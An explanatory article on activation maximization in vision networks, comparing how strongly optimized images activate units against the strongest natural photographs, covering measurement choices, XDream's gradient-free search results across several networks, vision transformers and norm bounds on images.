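# How strongly optimized images activate vision-model units, compared with the strongest natural images

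## What is compared and how the gap is measured

Activation maximization is a method for studying neural networks that process images. A researcher picks one part of a trained network, such as a single artificial neuron, and searches for the image that makes its output as large as possible. The search usually starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step. The final image often activates the neuron more strongly than any photograph in a collection of more than a million, and it may not look like a photograph. Researchers use such images to learn what parts of a network detect, so it matters whether the extra response reflects what the neuron normally detects or something found only by the search.

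### Units, activations and the search

A vision network is a chain of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. In a convolutional network, a layer applies the same small filter at every position of the image, so each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel or feature map.

A unit is the part of the network under study. It can be a neuron (one filter at one position), a whole channel, or an output logit, the raw score for a class such as "goldfish". It can also be a feature of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a layer's output as a sum of a few patterns from a large set. The activation, a(x), is the number the unit outputs for an image x.

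Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write the search as

x\* = arg max a(x), taken over all images x,

with the network's weights held fixed. The usual way to look for x\* is gradient ascent:

x(t+1) = x(t) + ε · ∂a/∂x, evaluated at x(t).

For each pixel, the derivative gives how fast the activation would rise if that pixel's value increased. Each step moves all pixels in the direction that raises the activation, and ε sets the step size. The result of these steps is the optimized image.

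Gradient ascent finds a local maximum at best, so the activation it reaches is a lower bound on the unit's maximum activation. The activation reached also depends on how many steps the researcher runs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) ran 2,560 steps for most of the images in *Feature Visualization* and noticed that the results kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially.

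Many methods restrict the search. Some fix or cap the image's norm, which is its size as a vector of pixel values. Others work on the image's Fourier transform, which describes the image as a sum of waves. The magnitude is the strength of the wave at each spatial frequency, and the phase is the wave's position.

The alternative to synthesis is to run a large set of photographs through the network and keep those with the highest activations, called natural exemplars. Nguyen and colleagues describe keeping the top nine as common practice. They note that the set may not contain an informative image, and that a photograph of a bird on a branch does not show whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds a third drawback, the computation needed to evaluate every unit on so many images.

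### Which number stands for the unit

A convolutional channel outputs a grid of activations, so comparing its response to different images requires reducing the grid to one number. Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli*, use only the centre position. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, average over all positions. *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2023) uses the squared norm, which is the sum of the squares of all entries. Vision transformers have no channels in this sense. They cut the image into patches and represent each patch with a vector called a token. For these networks, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, pick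 one entry of the vector and aggregate it over all tokens.

An invented example shows how much this matters. A channel has 14 × 14 = 196 positions. For a photograph containing one small object of the kind it detects, the channel outputs 10 at four positions and −2 at the other 192. For an optimized image that repeats the same pattern across the whole frame with a little more contrast, it outputs 12 everywhere. The table also uses the ReLU, which many networks apply after summing to replace negative values with zero.

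| Number compared | Photograph | Optimized image | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest single position | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Channel mean before the ReLU | −1.76 | 12 | −6.8 (meaningless) |
| Channel mean after the ReLU | 0.20 | 12 | 59 |
| Squared norm after the ReLU | 400 | 28,224 | 71 |

Where the pattern is present, the response differs by a fifth. The large ratios come almost entirely from the area the pattern fills. Real optimized images do repeat patterns in this way. Zhu and Cangelosi obtained clusters of ladybugs and butterflies from MobileNet, a small convolutional network, and Nguyen and colleagues describe pieces of bell pepper scattered over one image.

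The choice between a channel mean and a fixed centre position also changes which photographs become exemplars. With a channel mean, a close-up of fur or brickwork that fills the frame can score higher than a photograph with one perfect but small instance of the feature. With a fixed centre position, a photograph whose object sits off to the side scores poorly, while optimization puts the pattern exactly where the unit is, and this alone widens the gap somewhat.

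At a single position with a positive output, the value is the same before and after the ReLU. A mean over positions can differ greatly, because before the ReLU the negative values cancel positive ones, as in the table. Borowski and colleagues worked before the ReLU. One practical reason to do so is that the gradient after the ReLU is zero wherever the unit is off, which can leave a search from noise with no direction to follow. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that the negative values are often interpretable.

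For output units, the comparison also depends on whether activation is measured as the logit or the probability. A classifier turns its logits z into probabilities with the softmax function, p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), where the sum runs over all classes. With 1,000 classes, a target logit of 10 and all others at 0 give the target a probability of 0.957. A target logit of 0 and all others at −10 give the same probability. A search for high probability can therefore succeed by suppressing the other classes without raising the target logit. For this reason, the method in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) maximizes the logit.

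Probabilities also cannot exceed 1, so a large gap in logits can become a tiny gap in probability. If the best photograph already reaches 0.999, no image can exceed it by more than about 0.1%, however high its logit.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that maximizing the softmax favours images specific to one class, whereas an image with a high "hartebeest" logit may have an even higher "impala" logit because the two antelopes look alike. Olah and colleagues got better-looking images by maximizing logits but were unsure why; the softmax may simply be harder to optimize through.

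### Ratios, and what zero means

Let D be a stated set of real images. The natural maximum M is the highest activation of the unit over D, and the relative activation of an image x is

r(x) = a(x) / M.

The term comes from Xiao and Kreiman's *XDream* (2020), a study of a search method that needs no gradients. They call an image with r above 1 a super-stimulus. One of their units is the goldfish logit of CaffeNet, a version of the early image classifier AlexNet. Its highest activation for any photograph in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, was 40.55. The optimized image produced 72.42, a relative activation of 1.79.

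A ratio is meaningful only if zero means that none of the quantity is present, which isn't true of a logit. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so adding 20 to all 1,000 logits leaves every probability unchanged, but it lowers the goldfish ratio to 1.53. Subtracting 20 from all of them raises the ratio to 2.55. The difference between the two images' goldfish logits stays at 31.87 in both cases.

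Values before the ReLU are a milder case. At a single position, the unit passes a signal on only if its value is above zero, but that value includes a learned constant, the bias, which sets how strong the input must be to cross zero. If the natural maximum is 1 and the optimized image reaches 11, the ratio is 11. If the bias were 9 larger, the same two images would give 10 and 20, a ratio of 2. For a channel mean before the ReLU, zero isn't a threshold at all.

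Borowski and colleagues report that their synthetic images almost always produced activations about ten times those of their natural images. They compared channel means before the ReLU, and they averaged over a group of strong photographs instead of taking the single best. Their tenfold gap and the 1.79 for the goldfish logit therefore measure different quantities and are not a sound basis for ranking the two networks.

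One remedy is to measure distance in standard deviations. With μ and σ the mean and standard deviation of the activation over the photographs, the gap becomes

(a(x\*) − M) / σ.

This value doesn't change when a constant is added to the activation or when the activation is multiplied by a positive number, so it is suitable for comparing units on different scales. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) uses standard deviations to plot neurons and sparse-autoencoder features side by side. A researcher who prefers a ratio can compute (a(x\*) − μ) / (M − μ), which measures both activations from the unit's average.

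Measuring the gap in standard deviations can also mislead when a unit is rarely active. Suppose a unit outputs 1 on one photograph in a thousand and 0 on the rest. Its standard deviation is about 0.032, so each photograph that activates it lies more than 31 standard deviations above the mean. An optimized image with the same score would sound extreme, even though it activated the unit no more than those photographs do.

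The percentile, the share of photographs with a lower activation, avoids this problem. It depends only on the order of the activations, so rescaling that preserves the order doesn't change it. The percentile is useful for images within the natural range, but it can't measure how far an image exceeds that range, because every super-stimulus is at the 100th percentile whether it beats the best photograph by one percent or by a factor of ten.

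### How many photographs

A unit's natural maximum is its highest activation over a particular set of photographs. Adding photographs to the set can only raise the maximum or leave it unchanged. How fast it rises depends on the tail of the unit's activation distribution, which describes how quickly strong activations become rare.

Suppose first that the activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and that the photographs are independent draws. In units of standard deviation above the mean, the expected maximum over n photographs is

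E(n) = n ∫ x Φ(x)^(n−1) φ(x) dx,

where φ is the Gaussian density and Φ(x) the probability of a value below x. This is a special case of the general formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). Any one of the n photographs may be the strongest, which gives the factor n, and the other n − 1 must then lie below it. The integral comes to about 3.85 for 10,000 photographs and about 4.86 for a million. A hundredfold increase in data thus buys one standard deviation.

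Each additional draw raises the expected maximum by less. According to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, this maximum never exceeds √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean for n draws. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a closed formula that works up to a hundred million draws, where it yields about 5.7. They also estimate that the maximum varies between samples by about 0.30 standard deviations at 10,000 draws and 0.25 at a million.

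If a unit's responses to photographs are Gaussian and an optimized image activates it 10 standard deviations above the mean, a researcher would need on the order of 10²³ photographs to expect one as strong. No dataset could be that large. If the responses instead follow an exponential distribution, which has a heavier tail, the expected maximum is about 8.8 standard deviations above the mean over 10,000 photographs and about 13.4 over a million. The optimized image would then probably be a super-stimulus compared with the smaller set but not the larger one.

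Xiao and Kreiman found that in CaffeNet the highest natural activation grows slowly, close to logarithmically, with the number of images searched. An exponential tail produces logarithmic growth and a Gaussian tail produces slower growth, but the two curves look much alike over a few powers of ten. For the goldfish logit, the best of 10,000 random photographs reached 30.67, and the best of all 1,431,167 reached 40.55. Dividing the optimized image's activation by 30.67 instead of 40.55 would raise its relative activation from 1.79 to 2.36.

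The strongest natural activation also depends on what the photographs show. When Xiao and Kreiman sampled images from only ten categories, the maxima for units in late layers were clearly lower than with the same number of images sampled without that restriction. They suggest that ten categories contain too little variety in high-level features.

Studies compare optimized images with very different sets of natural images. Borowski and colleagues searched the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, and *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) used 599,552 of its training images. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), which studies a model that predicts human brain activity, used a single portrait photograph. The optimized stimulus activated the modelled face area about four times as strongly as that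 portrait, but this advantage may disappear in a comparison with the strongest of a million photographs.

### Two readings of a gap

If the measure is sensible and the reference set is large, but the optimized image still activates the unit far more than any natural image does, there are two ways to interpret the gap.

One possible reason for the gap is exploitation, where an image activates the unit through processing that natural images do not trigger. The network learned its weights from photographs, and training did little to directly constrain its behaviour on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything it normally receives. A search through all possible pixel patterns may find some that activate the unit in this way. Olah and colleagues found that an unrestricted search yields images full of noise and high-frequency patterns. They connect these with adversarial examples, which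 are images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. They think the patterns come partly from layers that skip or pool positions, because these layers imprint checkerboard patterns on the gradient.

Borowski and colleagues stopped optimizing images as soon as the activation matched that of strong photographs. Stopping early did not make the images look more natural, and they hardly resembled meaningful features. Their strangeness therefore does not require higher activations than photographs produce.

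The other reading is that the unit really does respond to some feature, with an activation that rises with the amount of that feature in the image, and that photographs contain less of it than an optimized image can. In a photograph, a feature rarely appears at full contrast, in the ideal position and with nothing else around it. An optimized image can meet all these conditions at once. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that Hubel and Wiesel found in a cat in the 1950s, which fired strongly for a bar of light at a certain orientation. Few natural scenes contain a bare bar of light, but the response still showed the experimenters what the cell detects.

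An optimized image can activate a unit more strongly than the best photograph even when the unit processes both in the same way. A linear unit, for example, has activation a(x) = w · x, where w is its vector of weights. For images of equal norm, the activation is proportional to cos θ, where θ is the angle between x and w. The optimized image points along w, so cos θ = 1. If the best photograph reaches only cos θ = 0.25, the optimized image activates the unit four times as strongly.

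People can't tell from an optimized image's appearance whether it shows what a unit responds to. If the linear unit's weights formed a pattern that looked like static to a human, the optimized image would look like static too, but it would still be what the unit responds to in every photograph. The fact that an image is artificial doesn't explain a gap in activation either. *CoSy* (2024) tested output units on generated images of 50 classes and found that they responded much as they did to photographs of the same classes, with only a slightly higher median for the generated images. The generator was not maximizing the units' activations.

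A unit's activation comes from units in earlier layers, so researchers could distinguish a real preference from exploitation by recording which of those earlier units are active for the optimized image and which for the natural exemplars. If the same earlier units are active for both, but more strongly for the optimized image, that favours a real preference. If the optimized image works through units that are inactive for the exemplars, that is exploitation. According to *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), natural exemplars pass this test automatically because they are natural images and the network processes them as such.

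Editing photographs is a less direct test. If the optimized image seems to show some feature, adding more of that feature to ordinary photographs should raise the unit's activation towards the level the optimized image produces. If it doesn't, that suggests the visible feature is not what raises the activation.

Both readings may hold for different units, or for different parts of one image. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* describes an intermediate case in its comment on the modelled face area, where the stimulus follows the model's face-like tuning further than photographs can, but the model does not respond to it as a face in any everyday sense. Goh and colleagues found neurons whose behaviour changes distinctly between medium and strong activations, so a fair test has to compare the optimized image with the strongest photographs, not typical ones.

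## Optimized images against 1.4 million photographs: the XDream tests

Xiao and Kreiman tested units in seven networks, taking 100 units from each of four layers per network. For each unit, they compared optimized images with the photograph that activated it most, out of 1,431,167 from ImageNet. They designed their method, XDream, for experiments on living neurons, where nobody knows the connections well enough to compute a gradient. XDream therefore had no access to the artificial networks' weights either, and could only present images and record the activations.

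### A search without gradients

XDream searches among the images that a generator can produce, rather than changing pixels directly. The generator is a separate network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers, called a code, into a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels. Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox trained it to reconstruct a photograph from the 4,096 activations that the photograph produces in fc6, a layer of CaffeNet. They also trained it to make images that a second network would classify as real. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* describes this generator as more expressive than those trained only to fool a second network, because it can turn codes that were not in its training data into patterns that resemble no particular object.

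An image of this size has 196,608 pixel values, so searching over codes reduces the number of dimensions by a factor of 48. The search starts from 20 random codes. The generator turns each code into an image, the unit's activation serves as the image's score, and a genetic algorithm uses the scores to make 20 new codes. Xiao and Kreiman give the steps and default settings in the 2019 version of their study:

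1. Each code i, with activation y(i), gets the weight w(i) = exp(s · (y(i) − y_min) / σ). Here y_min is the lowest activation in the current generation, σ is the standard deviation of its activations, and s = 2.
2. For each new code, the algorithm draws two parents. The probability of drawing code i is w(i) / Σ w(j).
3. The new code takes a random half of its numbers from one parent and the rest from the other.
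4. The algorithm picks half of the new code's numbers at random and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

With s = 2, an image whose activation is one standard deviation higher than another's is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to become a parent. The search runs for 500 generations, or 10,000 images. The optimized image is the best image of the last generation.

Researchers can calculate the best image for some units and check whether the search finds it. In CaffeNet's first layer, a unit's activation is a weighted sum of pixel values, so the best image has the highest possible value wherever the weight is positive and the lowest wherever it is negative. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, found that XDream's images for these units resembled the calculated best images. In another check, Xiao and Kreiman scored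 images by their similarity to a chosen picture instead of by a unit's activation. The search had only this one number for each image, but it recovered recognizable approximations of varied pictures, including computer renderings, a synthetic texture and museum objects.

### The goldfish unit

In XDream's search for images that activate CaffeNet's goldfish logit, the activation rose quickly, levelled off at around generation 300, after some 6,000 images, and ended at 72.42. The best of as many random photographs as the search used reached 30.67. The best in all of ImageNet, a set 143 times as large, reached 40.55, so the relative activation was 1.79.

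The reference set is demanding because it includes the photographs CaffeNet was trained on. Training raised the goldfish logit, relative to the other logits, on the goldfish pictures among them.

Because the natural maximum grows almost logarithmically with the number of photographs, the goldfish numbers allow a rough estimate of how many photographs it would take to match the optimized image. This is an illustration from one unit, not a result of the study. From 10,000 to 1,431,167 photographs is 2.16 tenfold increases, so the maximum grew by

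(40.55 − 30.67) / 2.16 ≈ 4.6 per tenfold increase.

The remaining distance to the optimized image takes

(72.42 − 40.55) / 4.6 ≈ 7 further tenfold increases,

which gives roughly 10¹³ photographs, or about nine million times the size of ImageNet. Unlike the ratio of 1.79, this estimate does not depend on where the logit's zero lies.

The estimate could be wrong by a wide margin. Its slope is based on two maxima, and the maximum for 10,000 photographs varies from one random sample to the next. If the tail is exponential, as logarithmic growth implies, a slope of 4.6 means that this maximum has a standard deviation of about 2.6. If the maximum had been one standard deviation lower, the estimate would have been about 5 × 10¹¹ photographs, and if it had been one standard deviation higher, about 4 × 10¹⁵.

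Growth may also slow beyond the range Xiao and Kreiman measured. If the logit followed a Gaussian distribution over photographs, the same two maxima would imply a few times 10¹⁶ photographs.

The number of additional photographs needed also depends on what they show. The strongest photographs for this unit show goldfish, one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so only about one photograph in a thousand is likely to activate it strongly. If the other 999 never activate it nearly as strongly, a collection of only goldfish photographs would need about 10¹⁰ of them instead of 10¹³.

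The activation from real goldfish photographs may also have an upper limit below 72.42, set by what goldfish look like and how cameras record them. The curve would then flatten out, and no number of photographs would be enough, even though the logarithmic formula gives a finite number.

### Results by layer and network

Ponce and colleagues ran the first tests on CaffeNet. They give another example, the honeycomb logit, where the optimized image activated the unit about 1.4 times as strongly as the best photograph. Xiao and Kreiman extended the comparison to two ResNets and three Inception networks, which are newer, deeper convolutional networks, and to PlacesCNN, which has CaffeNet's architecture but was trained on photographs of scenes. The table gives the p-values for their test of whether optimized images activated units more strongly than the natural maximum, corrected for the 28 tests.

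| Network | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | < 10⁻⁹ | < 10⁻⁹ | < 10⁻⁹ | < 10⁻⁹ |
| ResNet-v2, 152 layers | < 10⁻⁹ | < 10⁻⁹ | < 10⁻⁹ | < 10⁻⁹ |
| ResNet-v2, 269 layers | < 10⁻⁹ | < 10⁻⁹ | < 10⁻⁹ | < 10⁻⁹ |
| Inception-v3 | no significant excess | < 10⁻⁹ | < 10⁻⁹ | < 10⁻⁹ |
| Inception-v4 | 0.01 | < 10⁻⁹ | < 10⁻⁹ | < 10⁻⁹ |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | no significant excess | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | < 10⁻⁹ | < 10⁻⁹ |
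| PlacesCNN | < 10⁻⁶ | < 10⁻⁶ | < 10⁻⁶ | < 10⁻⁶ |

These p-values show how consistently the units in a layer exceed a relative activation of 1, but not by how much. If the optimized image beat the best photograph by only 1% for 80 of 100 units, a sign test would give a p-value of about 10⁻⁹. Xiao and Kreiman plot the sizes of the gaps, including the median for each layer, but do not give the numbers in the text.

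In every network, late layers reached higher relative activations than early and output layers, and in most networks middle layers did too. The generator might favour late layers, because it was trained to reconstruct images from the activations of fc6, the late layer tested in CaffeNet. Xiao and Kreiman repeated the search with generators trained on other CaffeNet layers, from conv4 to fc8, and fc6 units still reached higher relative activations than units in the early and output layers. The difference between late and output layers is harder to interpret, because output activations are logits, and a ratio of logits depends on their arbitrary zero point.

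In the early layers of Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2, the optimized images did not reliably beat even the best of 10,000 random photographs (p = 0.2 and p = 0.09). Early units see only a small patch of the image and respond to simple patterns such as edges, so a large collection of photographs may already contain patches close to the ideal. This cannot fully explain the result, because optimized images did beat the photographs in the early layers of CaffeNet and both ResNets. The search may have missed stronger images in the two Inception networks.

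Xiao and Kreiman took the natural maxima for PlacesCNN from ImageNet, which consists mainly of pictures of objects, but PlacesCNN was trained on scenes. A million photographs of scenes might well contain images that activate its units more strongly, which would lower the relative activations.

### How good the search is

The search reaches similar activations from different random starts. Xiao and Kreiman repeated it from ten random sets of starting codes, and the final activation varied with a standard deviation of less than 10%. For the goldfish logit, a change of 10% in either direction would leave the relative activation between 1.6 and 2.0. The images differed in their pixels but had similar colours and shapes. Blending the codes of two such images equally gave an image that still activated the unit more than most ImageNet photographs did. But in CaffeNet's late and output layers, the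 blend activated the unit less than either original did, so the strongest images for a unit may lie in separate regions of the search space.

Optimized images can activate a unit much more strongly when the search starts from the unit's strongest photographs. For each CaffeNet unit, Xiao and Kreiman started one search from its 20 strongest photographs, one from 20 in the middle of its ranking and one from its 20 weakest. They converted photographs into codes in two ways, one of which used the photographs' fc6 activations, the kind of input the generator learned to turn back into images. With these codes, the median relative activation in the output layer ended up about 0.7 higher when the search started from the strongest photographs than from the weakest. The difference was about 0.5 in fc6, and about 0.1 and not significant in the early layer. Starting from middling or weak photographs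 did about as well as starting from random codes.

A search of 10,000 images from a random start therefore stops well below the highest activation possible in the later layers, so the measured gaps there are too small. A search that starts from a unit's best photographs reaches higher activation, which also fits the idea that a super-stimulus shares something with those photographs. This is weak evidence, because features that the starting images share with the photographs may disappear over 500 generations.

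Xiao and Kreiman also tested two optimizers that estimate a gradient by scoring random variations of a code. For noise-free units, both reached higher activations than the genetic algorithm in CaffeNet's late and output layers and in the output layer of Inception-ResNet-v2, but lower activations in CaffeNet's early and middle layers.

Wang and Ponce (2022), in *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control*, tested more optimizers with the same generator. The most successful family, CMA (covariance matrix adaptation), samples codes from a Gaussian distribution and moves its centre towards the highest-scoring codes. In noise-free tests on 70 AlexNet units, CMA reached on average 196% of the genetic algorithm's activation. Their own variant, SphereCMA, keeps all codes at a fixed length and did even better. In the output layer, SphereCMA reached 87% of the highest activation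 any method found for the unit, compared with 31% for the genetic algorithm.

Multiplying XDream's relative activations by these factors would be wrong, because Wang and Ponce allowed only 3,000 images per search, and the goldfish search needed about twice that many to level off. CMA's advantage may come partly from improving faster, and that part would shrink in a longer search.

Gradient ascent also gets more information from each image than any of these methods. One backward pass through the generator and the network shows how the activation would change with each of the 4,096 numbers in a code, whereas XDream gets only the activation itself. Gradient methods may therefore find larger gaps than XDream did. Borowski and colleagues found a tenfold gap with gradient ascent, but they compared channel means instead of single positions, so their result cannot confirm this.

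Noise makes the search harder. A living neuron responds differently each time it sees the same image, so Xiao and Kreiman replaced each activation with a random count of nerve impulses, or spikes, whose average was proportional to the activation. When a strong photograph produced about 20 spikes, a random variation of about 22%, the genetic algorithm's images still activated units in CaffeNet's middle and late layers significantly more than the best ImageNet photograph did. In the output layer, the optimized images were no longer significantly better than the best random photographs (p = 0.19). When a strong photograph produced 5 spikes, a variation of about 45%, XDream still found super-stimuli for around half the units in every layer they tested except the output layer.

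Noise also reversed the ranking of the optimizers. With noise, the genetic algorithm did at least as well as both alternatives in every layer, which is a good reason to prefer it for living neurons. It is a conservative choice for measuring the gap in an artificial network, because the alternatives ranked higher without noise.

### What the generator contributes

The generator makes a search with only 10,000 images practical and steers the results towards patterns found in photographs. Xiao and Kreiman tested eight generators, each trained to reverse a different CaffeNet layer, and also searched over raw pixels. Most generators based on the middle and later layers performed about equally well. Searching over raw pixels worked poorly for units in most layers, but it did as well as the generators for units in the early layer conv2.

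Images outside the generator's range may still activate units strongly, even though the search over raw pixels failed. With so many dimensions and so few images tested, a search without gradients may simply miss them. The generator also does not produce strong images by itself. In a survey of twelve optimizers, Wang and Ponce included a baseline that drew 3,000 random codes and kept the best image. Averaged over units from two networks and several noise levels, this baseline reached 14% of the highest activation found for each unit, compared with 70% for CMA.

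XDream's optimized images may activate units more strongly than photographs partly because they have higher contrast, rather than a better pattern. Wang and Ponce report that changing the length of a code mainly changes the contrast of the resulting image, and that higher-contrast images usually activate units more strongly. In their CMA searches, the codes grew steadily longer. XDream keeps pixel values within the valid range but does not otherwise limit contrast.

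XDream's images do not look like realistic photographs. For the loudspeaker logit in CaffeNet, the best ImageNet image shows a loudspeaker, while the optimized image has loudspeaker-like features but no realistic object. Some features of the images come from the generator rather than the unit. For example, Ponce and colleagues noticed a patch with a characteristic shape to the right of the centre in many generated images and traced it to a known fault in the generator's training.

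The effect is not specific to CaffeNet, since optimized images also activated units in the ResNets and Inception networks more strongly than the strongest natural images did. This matters because the generator was trained on CaffeNet's activations and might be especially good at activating that network's units. The generator and all of these networks were trained on ImageNet, but units in PlacesCNN, which was not, had super-stimuli too. A generator trained on photographs of scenes also performed about as well as the original on both CaffeNet and PlacesCNN.

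This does not rule out exploitation, since convolutional networks that learn similar features may also share weaknesses. Xiao and Kreiman say their generators may suit the task unusually well because they are built on features that such networks have in common. They propose trying generators that do not rely on these features.

### Vision transformers

The artificial networks used to test XDream were all convolutional. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* found its fourfold gap between an optimized image and a single portrait using V-JEPA 2, a 40-layer vision transformer trained on video. TRIBE v2 uses V-JEPA 2's activations to predict the response at about 20,000 points on the surface of the brain. The optimization target was the average prediction over 104 points in the fusiform face area, a region that responds more to faces than to other objects.

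Gradient ascent produced a greyscale image with a predicted response of 0.339, which is 4.2 times the portrait's 0.080. Zero on this scale is roughly the average signal rather than no response. Random noise gives about −0.02, and measuring both images from that level lowers the ratio to 3.6. The search also penalized responses elsewhere in the brain, so it may have missed images with a higher response in the face area.

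A colour version of the search reached almost the same value, 0.343, but added high-frequency texture over the face. The study attributes part of the colour image's activation to this texture and considers the greyscale result a better measure of the response to face-like structure.

*What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) places optimized images for transformer features next to the ImageNet photographs that activate the same features most. Some of the transformers were trained with CLIP, which teaches a network to match images with their captions. One CLIP feature has an optimized image that resembles skulls and tombstones, and its strongest photographs include skeletons, zombies and bloody weapons. Another has an optimized image with a disco ball, while its photographs show boomboxes, speakers and a record player. The optimized image and the photographs share a theme, but often not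 the same objects. Such pairs help identify what a feature responds to, but the shared theme doesn't indicate how large the gap in activation is.

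## Optimization with a bound on image size

Part of the gap found with XDream may come from the optimized images' higher contrast. Researchers can limit this effect by bounding the image's norm, ‖x‖ = √(Σ xᵢ²), where the xᵢ are the pixel values.

### The original formulation

Activation maximization had such a bound from the start. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, defined the optimized image as

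x\* = arg max a(x), taken over all images with ‖x‖ = ρ,

where ρ is a fixed number. They studied small networks that had learned without labels from handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels or from 12 × 12 patches of natural images. The search began with random pixels. After every gradient step, they rescaled the image so that its norm equalled the average norm in the dataset.

For a unit in the first layer, the optimized image is proportional to the unit's weights. For deeper units, most of the nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. This was no longer true when Erhan and colleagues enlarged the patches to 20 × 20 pixels. The optimized images looked more like parts of training images than like whole ones, and the researchers thought parts might more accurately represent what a single unit does.

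A fixed norm does not keep each pixel within the valid range. Erhan and colleagues tried keeping the pixel values of the digit images between 0 and 1 and got worse results. They accepted values outside the range because they wanted a picture of the unit's filter, which need not be a valid input.

### Why contrast alone raises activation

Erhan's networks used the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that levels off at 0 and 1, unlike the ReLU, which has no upper limit. A second-layer unit in these networks sums first-layer outputs that never exceed 1, so its activation is limited however large the pixel values are.

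Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*, show what follows for a ReLU network without biases. If every pixel value is k times as large, for any k above 0, each filter's output is also k times as large. The ReLU preserves the factor, because max(0, kz) = k · max(0, z). So do pooling and skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. For the whole network,

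f(kx) = k f(x).

Doubling the pixel values doubles every activation, and without a bound there is no maximum. The same equation separates size from pattern. Writing u(x) = x / ‖x‖ for the image rescaled to norm 1, the relative activation of an optimized image x\* against the best photograph p is

r = (‖x\*‖ / ‖p‖) · (a(u(x\*)) / a(u(p))).

If x\* has three times the norm of p and three times its activation, its pattern is no better than the photograph's.

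The effect of scaling an image by k depends on which colour the network receives as zero. If zero is black, a larger k increases both the image's brightness and its contrast. If the researcher first subtracts the dataset's average colour, a larger k only increases differences from that colour.

Most networks have biases. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) describe how a ReLU network divides its input space into regions. Within each region, the same ReLUs are on and the output is Vx + b, with V and b constant. As an image x is scaled up by a factor k, kx eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the activation changes at a constant rate as k grows, so if it is rising, biases do not stop it.

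Biases can also make a unit's activation grow more than proportionally with contrast. Suppose a photograph contributes Vx = 6 to a unit with b = −5, so the activation is 1. If doubling the contrast leaves the same ReLUs on, the activation rises sevenfold, to 12 − 5 = 7. With b = +5, it would less than double, from 11 to 17.

In trained networks, biases have a large effect at low contrast. Geng and colleagues multiplied ImageNet test images by factors below 1. A standard ResNet-50 classified 75.4% of the original images correctly, but only 47.3% at a factor of 0.1 and 0.2% at 0.01. A version without biases stayed at 73.8% throughout. They did not test factors above 1, so their results do not show how activations grow when contrast rises above normal.

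Normalization layers rescale activations inside the network, and their effect depends on where they get their statistics. Batch normalization, once training is over, uses a stored mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its output for an input kz is

γ(kz − μ) / σ + β = k(γ/σ)z + (β − γμ/σ),

where γ and β are learned constants. This is a weight and a bias, so contrast still raises activation.

Layer normalization, common in vision transformers, computes the mean m and standard deviation s from the current input. Multiplying the input by k multiplies both of them by k, and the factor cancels:

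(kz − km) / (ks) = (z − m) / s.

Normalization gives every vector with d entries a length of √d before applying the learned constants. The activation of a unit computed from this vector with weights w therefore has an upper limit, whatever the image's contrast. The activation can still change somewhat with contrast, because a transformer adds position signals and biases that do not scale with the image. If the researcher measures a unit before normalization, its activation can keep growing with contrast.

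Limits on pixel values also end the growth. Hein and colleagues note that their result about unlimited scaling does not directly apply to images, whose values lie between 0 and 1. How far an image's norm can exceed a photograph's within these limits depends on the photograph. If pixel values run from −0.5 to 0.5, with mid-grey at zero, an image with every pixel at an extreme has twice the norm of a photograph whose root-mean-square value is 0.25.

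### The gap for a linear unit

Even when all images have the same norm, an optimized image activates a linear unit more strongly than photographs do. At a fixed norm ρ, the unit's activation depends only on the angle θ between the image and the weights w. The highest possible activation is ρ‖w‖, and a photograph with cos θ = c reaches a fraction c of it. If that is the best photograph, the optimized image activates the unit 1/c times as strongly.

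With c = 0.4, the optimized image reaches a relative activation of 2.5 even though the unit is working normally. A cosine of 0.4 is a good match compared with that of a random pattern unrelated to the weights, which typically has a magnitude of about 1/√144 ≈ 0.08 for patches of 12 × 12 pixels.

A gap alone therefore does not show exploitation. Exploitation is still possible, though, because the linear argument holds in a deep network only while the optimized image stays in the same region as the photograph, where the same V applies to both.

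### What each bound leaves free

Researchers bound images in several ways, and the choice affects both the optimized image and the measured gap.

| Bound | What it limits | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed norm | The total over all pixels | Where in the image, and at which frequencies, the contrast lies |
| L2 penalty | The same total, at a strength the researcher sets | The final norm, which varies between units, and the frequencies |
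| Pixel range | The value of each pixel | Full contrast at every pixel, at any frequency |
| Total variation | Differences between neighbouring pixels | The level of uniform areas and, in some networks, overall contrast |

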